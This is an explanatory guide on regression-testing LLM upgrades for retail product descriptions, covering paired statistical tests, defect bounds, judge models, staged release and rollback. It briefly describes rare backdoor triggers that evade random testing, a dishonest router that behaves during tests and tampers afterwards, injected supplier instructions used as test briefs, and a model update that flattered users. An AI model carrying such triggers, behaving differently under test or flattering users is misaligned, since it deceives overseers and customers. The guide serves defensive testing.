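A planned upgrade needs the same checks as a standby model, and so does any other change to the system that generates the texts, such as an edited template, a new host or a different guardrail. Programmers call this regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important test cases for AI features that run automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. The owner then accepts or reverses the change.

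Suppose the snapshot that writes the retailer's kettle texts will retire in three months, and its successor scores higher on every published benchmark.

### Higher average scores can hide new failures

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 classify online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic. They tried four prompts and compared each older version with each newer one. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons. Where it rose, the newer version nearly always misclassified at least one case that the older one had classified correctly.

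In one dataset, 90% of the new errors involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing "slices", or groups of similar requests. The retailer might group its requests by product, such as kettles, knives and insect sprays.

The best prompt can change with the model too. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two examples. A retailer that changes models should expect to rewrite some prompts. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio runs its tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail and repeats until everything passes. The first migration took a couple of months, and the method later cut this to a couple of weeks. Rewriting a prompt until it passes can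 fit it too closely to the test cases, so the retailer should set some briefs aside for a final test.

A new model version can match the old one's average score and still fail on many cases the old one got right. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study by Apple researchers, compared Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 after fine-tuning both for the same multiple-choice test. Accuracy rose from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, but 10.27% of the answers changed from right to wrong, so about 10.44% must have changed from wrong to right. When the two models summarised conversations, the average score also rose slightly, but 49% of the individual summaries scored lower. Extra training cut the new multiple-choice errors by about 40%, but a customer of a closed model usually can't retrain it that way.

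Later studies found similar reversals. *ReCatcher* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing declarations and imports, a narrow part of programming. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each, to separate real changes from random variation. The newer models gained 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points overall. But the chance of a correct answer reliably changed on 21% of the questions for one pair and 28% for the other, rising on some and falling on others. One new model got worse at physics and the other at law.

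Cacioli also checked what a tester would find by asking each question only once. For the first pair, this method flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those were noise. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. A single bad text about kettles is therefore weak evidence that the new version has a problem with kettles. In this experiment, three answers per question were enough for fairly reliable results.

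In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether signals such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the old and new models' probabilities could predict which requests an update will break. The most useful signal varied with the task and the update. In three trials, they sent the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk back to the old model, and only one trial produced a clear net gain. These signals also require internal model data that many hosted services don't return, so the retailer has to run the briefs and read the texts.

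### Setting the limits before seeing the results

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write down what a model must do, group their tests by type of risk and block any update that fails a group. In the paper's example of a programming assistant, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, every structured answer must have the right format and no code may break the security rules.

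They tried this on seven Claude models with only 25 prompts, which they ran by hand three to five times each. Even so, they found problems that an overall score could have hidden. One model wrapped its output in extra data, and another wrote in the wrong programming language. They also saw a function pass all its tests one day and fail one the next, and took this as a sign of a silent change, though ordinary random variation could also explain it. They acknowledge choosing their limits by intuition.

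The retailer should set its own limits before it generates any test texts, because people tend to excuse a failure when a deadline is close. The limits might be:

- no banned health claims in 3,000 texts;
- no wrong wattage or capacity in 3,000 texts;
- no brand's share of mentions up or down by more than two percentage points;
- no more than 20 refusals in 3,000 requests.

An editor who senses a problem that the tests didn't measure should also be able to stop the release. OpenAI overruled such doubts before releasing the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

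### Recording the configuration

The retailer next records everything it can see of the serving configuration, for both the old version and the new one:

- the model name it requests and the name that comes back;
- the provider, region, router and permitted hosts;
- the version and content hash of the prompt template;
- the guardrail version, sampling settings and amount of reasoning;
- the fallback models and the version of its own software.

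This record lets the retailer repeat a test, find out what differs between two batches and go back to the old setup. The retailer should store it with every batch of texts, under permissions that stop the generating software from editing it.

The record can't reveal a change that the provider makes behind an unchanged name.

### Confirming the source and route

A test is useful only if it runs on the system that will write the published texts, so the retailer first repeats the earlier checks on model files, suppliers and the model names in responses.

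The test requests should use the production account, region and router. A programmer who tests on the model developer's own service and then releases through Bedrock may have tested different filters from those used in production. If a router can choose among several hosts, the retailer should restrict the router to one host or test each separately.

These checks don't show whether the model writes well. They can also miss a dishonest router that behaves correctly during the test and starts tampering later, so some of them have to continue after release.

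### Running both versions on the same briefs

A brief is everything the retailer sends the model for one product, including the instructions and the product data. The retailer might draw 1,000 briefs at random from last month's production and have both versions write a text for each. Since both versions get the same briefs, a difference in the results can't be due to one having easier products.

Suppose the texts turn out like this:

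| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 950 | 30 |
| **Old version fails** | 12 | 8 |

The new version failed 38 briefs and the old one 20. The 958 briefs on which both passed or both failed say nothing about which version is better, so McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the other 42. If the versions were equally good, each of these 42 would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, is

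*p* = 2 × Σₖ₌₀¹² C(42, *k*) / 2⁴² ≈ 0.008

where C(42, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* briefs from 42. A fair coin would produce such a split less than once in 100 tries, so the new version is probably worse on this mix of products.

Random variation in the answers doesn't invalidate this test. It adds briefs that only one version fails, but if the versions are equally good, it adds them equally on both sides. Because of this variation, some of the 30 briefs would pass on a second attempt, so a brief should be run several more times before anyone rewrites the template because of it.

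Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To reduce it, the retailer can lower the limit for each test to 0.5% (0.005). The result of 0.008 would then narrowly miss the limit, and it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with 1,000 new briefs.

The old version may have drifted since the retailer approved it. If both versions are now vague about knife safety, comparing them will show no difference. The retailer should therefore also compare the new version's texts with texts it saved when it approved the old version.

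### How many clean texts are enough

The paired test shows which version is better, but not whether the better one is good enough. If a share *d* of a version's texts are defective, the chance that *n* random texts contain no defect is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If all *n* texts are clean, the highest defect rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the *d* that makes this chance 5%. This 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.

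| Texts checked, with no defects found | 95% upper bound | Defective texts a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Even if an editor reads 300 texts and finds no defects, the version could still put 100 defective texts a day on the shop pages. Lowering the upper bound on the defect rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean texts. If one text has a defect, the retailer needs to check about 4,700 in total, with no further defects, to reach the same bound.

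Generating 3,000 texts takes about seven hours at the retailer's normal rate, and reading them at one minute each takes about 50 hours. Software can check all 3,000 for some defects while people read a few hundred for the rest, but each method's bound then applies only to the defects it can detect. If a program detects 80% of wrong wattages, 3,000 clean results give an upper bound of about 0.125% on the rate of wrong wattages, rather than 0.1%.

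The bound also applies to the product range as a whole, not to each category. If insect sprays make up 1% of the range, about 30 of the 3,000 random briefs will be for them, and even if all 30 texts are clean, the bound for that category is 9.5%. The retailer should test an extra 300 briefs from each category where an error could hurt somebody, such as insect sprays, knives and child safety products.

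Random testing is nearly useless against a rare backdoor. If a trigger occurs in one brief in 100,000, the chance that 3,000 random briefs include it is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

At full production, the same trigger would appear about once every ten days. The retailer would need to test about 300,000 random briefs for a 95% chance of including the trigger. Even then, one odd text could easily go unnoticed.

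### What to check in each text

| Check | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Product facts | Software compares every number, material and feature with the database | False claims that the database doesn't cover, such as "the quietest kettle on the market" |
| Brand rules | Software checks spelling, length, format and banned words, and counts brands across the whole batch | A slant in the choice of adjectives |
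| Links | Software rejects every address that isn't on the approved list | A recommendation without a link, or an approved site that someone has taken over |
| People and firms | Software extracts names and flags any that aren't in the brief | A person whom the text describes but doesn't name |
| Refusals | Software counts refusals, empty answers and fallback texts in each category | An answer that avoids the subject without refusing |

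The check on people and firms matters because a made-up endorsement from a chef, or an accusation that a competitor sells unsafe toasters, can lead to a legal claim. In ordinary product descriptions, nearly every name should come from the brief, so this check is easier to automate than for a newspaper.

The retailer should also include briefs that are likely to cause mistakes. It might leave out a kettle's wattage to see whether the model invents one, or add an instruction to recommend Brand X descaler to a supplier's data. A random sample of production briefs rarely contains such cases, so the retailer should put them in a separate set with its own limits.

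These checks can't show why a text is wrong. The retailer can narrow down the cause by changing one part at a time, for example by running the new model with the old template.

### Using a model as the judge

It is hard to check with fixed rules whether a text exaggerates or sounds like the retailer's brand, so companies often use another model, called a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a judge's raw scores are misleading because it rejects some good texts and passes some bad ones, and these errors don't generally cancel out.

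Suppose 98% of the new version's texts are good. The judge passes 95% of good texts and rejects 80% of bad ones. It will pass

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 93.5%

of the batch. The retailer would conclude that 6.5% of its texts are defective, more than three times the true figure of 2%.

To correct the result, people label a sample of texts that the judge has also scored. This gives the judge's sensitivity *q*₁, the share of good texts it passes, and its specificity *q*₀, the share of bad texts it rejects. If the judge passes a share *p* of the whole batch, the corrected share of good texts is

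(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

Here that is 0.735 / 0.75, or 98%, which is correct.

The correction needs a large sample of labelled texts. If the retailer measured the judge's 95% pass rate on only 100 good texts, the true rate could easily be 90% or 98%. The same formula would then put the share of good texts at 105%, which is impossible, or at 94%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected results can become unstable when the labelled sample is small. In its test on biology questions, diagnostic measures could reveal that a comparison was unreliable but couldn't fix a poor judge's results.

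Rare defects are harder still. If ten of a day's 10,000 texts are bad, this judge will reject about eight of them, along with some 500 good ones. An editor would have to read all 508 or so to find the eight. That is less work than reading all 10,000, but the judge's verdicts alone can't establish a defect rate of 0.1%.

The judge is usually a hosted model too, so it can drift. Suppose an update makes it stricter, and it passes only 90% of good texts. If the retailer's texts haven't changed, the judge will pass 88.6% of them. The old correction will turn this into an estimate that 91.5% are good, and the defect rate will seem to have risen from 2% to 8.5%. A judge that became more lenient would be worse, because it could hide a real decline in quality.

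The retailer can guard against this by keeping about 1,000 texts that people have labelled, including plenty of bad ones, and having the judge score them again before each use. If the judge used to pass 95% of the good texts and now passes 90%, it has changed. The judge should also run on a pinned snapshot, and the retailer should never replace the judge and the writing model at the same time. A judge from another developer may help, because related models may miss the same mistakes.

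### Blind comparison by people

Some differences are easier to notice than to define in advance, so an editor sees two texts for the same product side by side, in random order and without labels, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. Editors who know which text comes from the expensive new model may favour it. The people who chose the model or wrote its prompt shouldn't do the comparing.

If editors have no real preference, they will choose the new version in about 100 of 200 decided pairs, and the number will fall between 86 and 114 about 95% of the time, so a result of 125 would show a real preference. A slight preference, such as 55%, needs about 800 pairs to detect reliably. At a minute per pair, 200 pairs take less than half a working day and 800 take nearly two working days.

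Editors can judge tone, clarity and usefulness this way. But they rarely look up facts and may prefer a confident text with a wrong wattage, so their preference shouldn't outweigh a failed fact check. They also won't notice that Brand X appears too often if each editor sees only a few kettle texts. Editors should write a short reason for each choice, because ten comments that the new texts "sound pushy" may reveal a problem nobody thought to test for.

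### Releasing to 5% of products

A version that passes can start with a small share of the real work. Programmers call this a staged or canary release. At 5%, the new version writes 500 texts a day and the old one writes the other 9,500. The retailer's software should choose the products at random, because a trial on toasters alone wouldn't show how the new version describes insect sprays.

This step reveals problems that a test batch can't, such as usage limits at busy times, unexpected costs and complaints from shoppers. It also limits the damage. If 1% of the new version's texts are defective, five reach the shop each day instead of 100.

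The smaller share also slows detection. If one text in 1,000 is defective, the first day's 500 texts have a 39% chance of including at least one. After a week and 3,500 texts, the chance rises to 97%. Somebody still has to recognise the defect, so the release should last long enough for editors to read a sample and for complaints to arrive.

Changes in brand counts take about as long to detect. If the old version mentions Brand X in 5% of its texts, chance alone can easily move the new version's figure by two percentage points on the first day. A rise to 9% would be detectable that day, but a rise to 6% would not. After a week, this variation shrinks to about 0.7 points, so the smaller rise becomes detectable too.

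A small release is even less likely than the test batch to expose the rare trigger. If the new version writes 500 texts a day, it would receive a brief that occurs once in 100,000 about once every 200 days.

If the first week goes well, the retailer might move to 25% for another week and then to 100%. It should use the limits it set at the start and not stop the trial as soon as one day's figures look good.

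### Monitoring after full release

The provider can change a filter the day after the retailer finishes testing, so some tests have to continue. The software can check facts, links, names and refusals in every text before publication. Once a week, it can run 300 fixed briefs and compare the results with those from the release. Brand counts come from normal production at no extra cost. Where the service allows it, the change detectors that track log probabilities or border inputs can give an earlier warning.

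Fixed briefs make results comparable over time, but they gradually stop reflecting what the shop sells. A set from last winter includes heaters but no fans. The retailer should add new briefs each season and keep the old ones as a separate series.

There is no settled standard for this work. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US government's standards institute, says that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring AI systems after release.

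### Rolling back

To roll back to the previous version, the retailer needs a working copy of the old configuration, an account that can still use it and a named person who may make the switch without waiting for a meeting. The quickest arrangement is to keep the version numbers of the approved model, template and guardrail in one settings file, which the release pipeline can replace as a unit. Restoring the old model with the new template would create a combination that nobody has tested.

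The switch affects only new texts. If the retailer discovers a fault after a week at 5%, about 3,500 pages may need checking, compared with 70,000 after a week at full release. Because the software stores a configuration record with each text, it can find those pages and either take them down or restore the previous descriptions. It can't recall a newsletter or remove copies that other sites have made.

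Rollback also depends on the old version still being available and behaving as it did. Once the provider retires a snapshot, the retailer needs its standby. If the fault lies in a filter or server that both versions use, rolling back won't fix it. After tampering, the latest saved configuration may already contain the attacker's instruction, so the retailer needs one saved before the intrusion. A timed rehearsal with a few texts before each release will show whether the old version still responds and whether the person in charge has the right permissions.

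### Advice and requirements

Two widely used guides cover parts of this procedure: the generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) and *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice.

| Step | NIST | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Record the configuration | List the underlying models, their versions and the means of access | Keep a signed, up-to-date inventory of components |
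| Confirm the source | Assess suppliers and keep a list of approved ones | Use verifiable sources, file hashes and signatures |
| Test before release | Set minimum thresholds for a "go" or "no-go" decision | Test the model for the intended use, including with simulated attacks |
| Allow for errors in the tests | Estimate and document the bias and variance of each measure | Be aware that developers can tune models to pass published benchmarks |
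| Release in stages | Consider staged release as one option | Nothing specific |
| Monitor | Monitor outside suppliers' systems continuously | Audit suppliers regularly and look for signs of tampering |
| Roll back | Test fallbacks, which may include manual work, and set criteria for switching a system off | Nothing specific |

OWASP mainly addresses altered components and untrustworthy suppliers, while NIST covers more of the release process. Neither specifies how many texts to test, what share of the work to give a new version at first, or when to roll back. NIST warns against drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests, which would include a test based on an editor's 30 favourite kettle briefs.

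NIST describes its framework as voluntary, and OWASP's list has no legal force of its own. The cloud platforms' documentation mixes advice with rules that customers can't avoid. Bedrock will run even if a customer ignores all of AWS's recommendations on logs, permissions and release pipelines, but Microsoft's retirement dates apply to every customer, whatever upgrade policy they have chosen.

OWASP's advice to stay on a maintained version can conflict with the retailer's wish to keep a version it has tested. The retailer has the most time to satisfy both if it starts the tests as soon as the provider announces a successor.

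Some of the advice becomes binding if a contract includes it. NIST suggests terms that assign responsibility for changes such as drift and require suppliers to report serious incidents. A retailer may get such terms from an agency or a small host, but probably not from a large developer with standard conditions. Laws on product safety and misleading advertising apply to the finished descriptions whether or not the retailer followed either guide.

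The retailer can also bind its own staff by setting the release pipeline to reject any version without a complete set of passing results.
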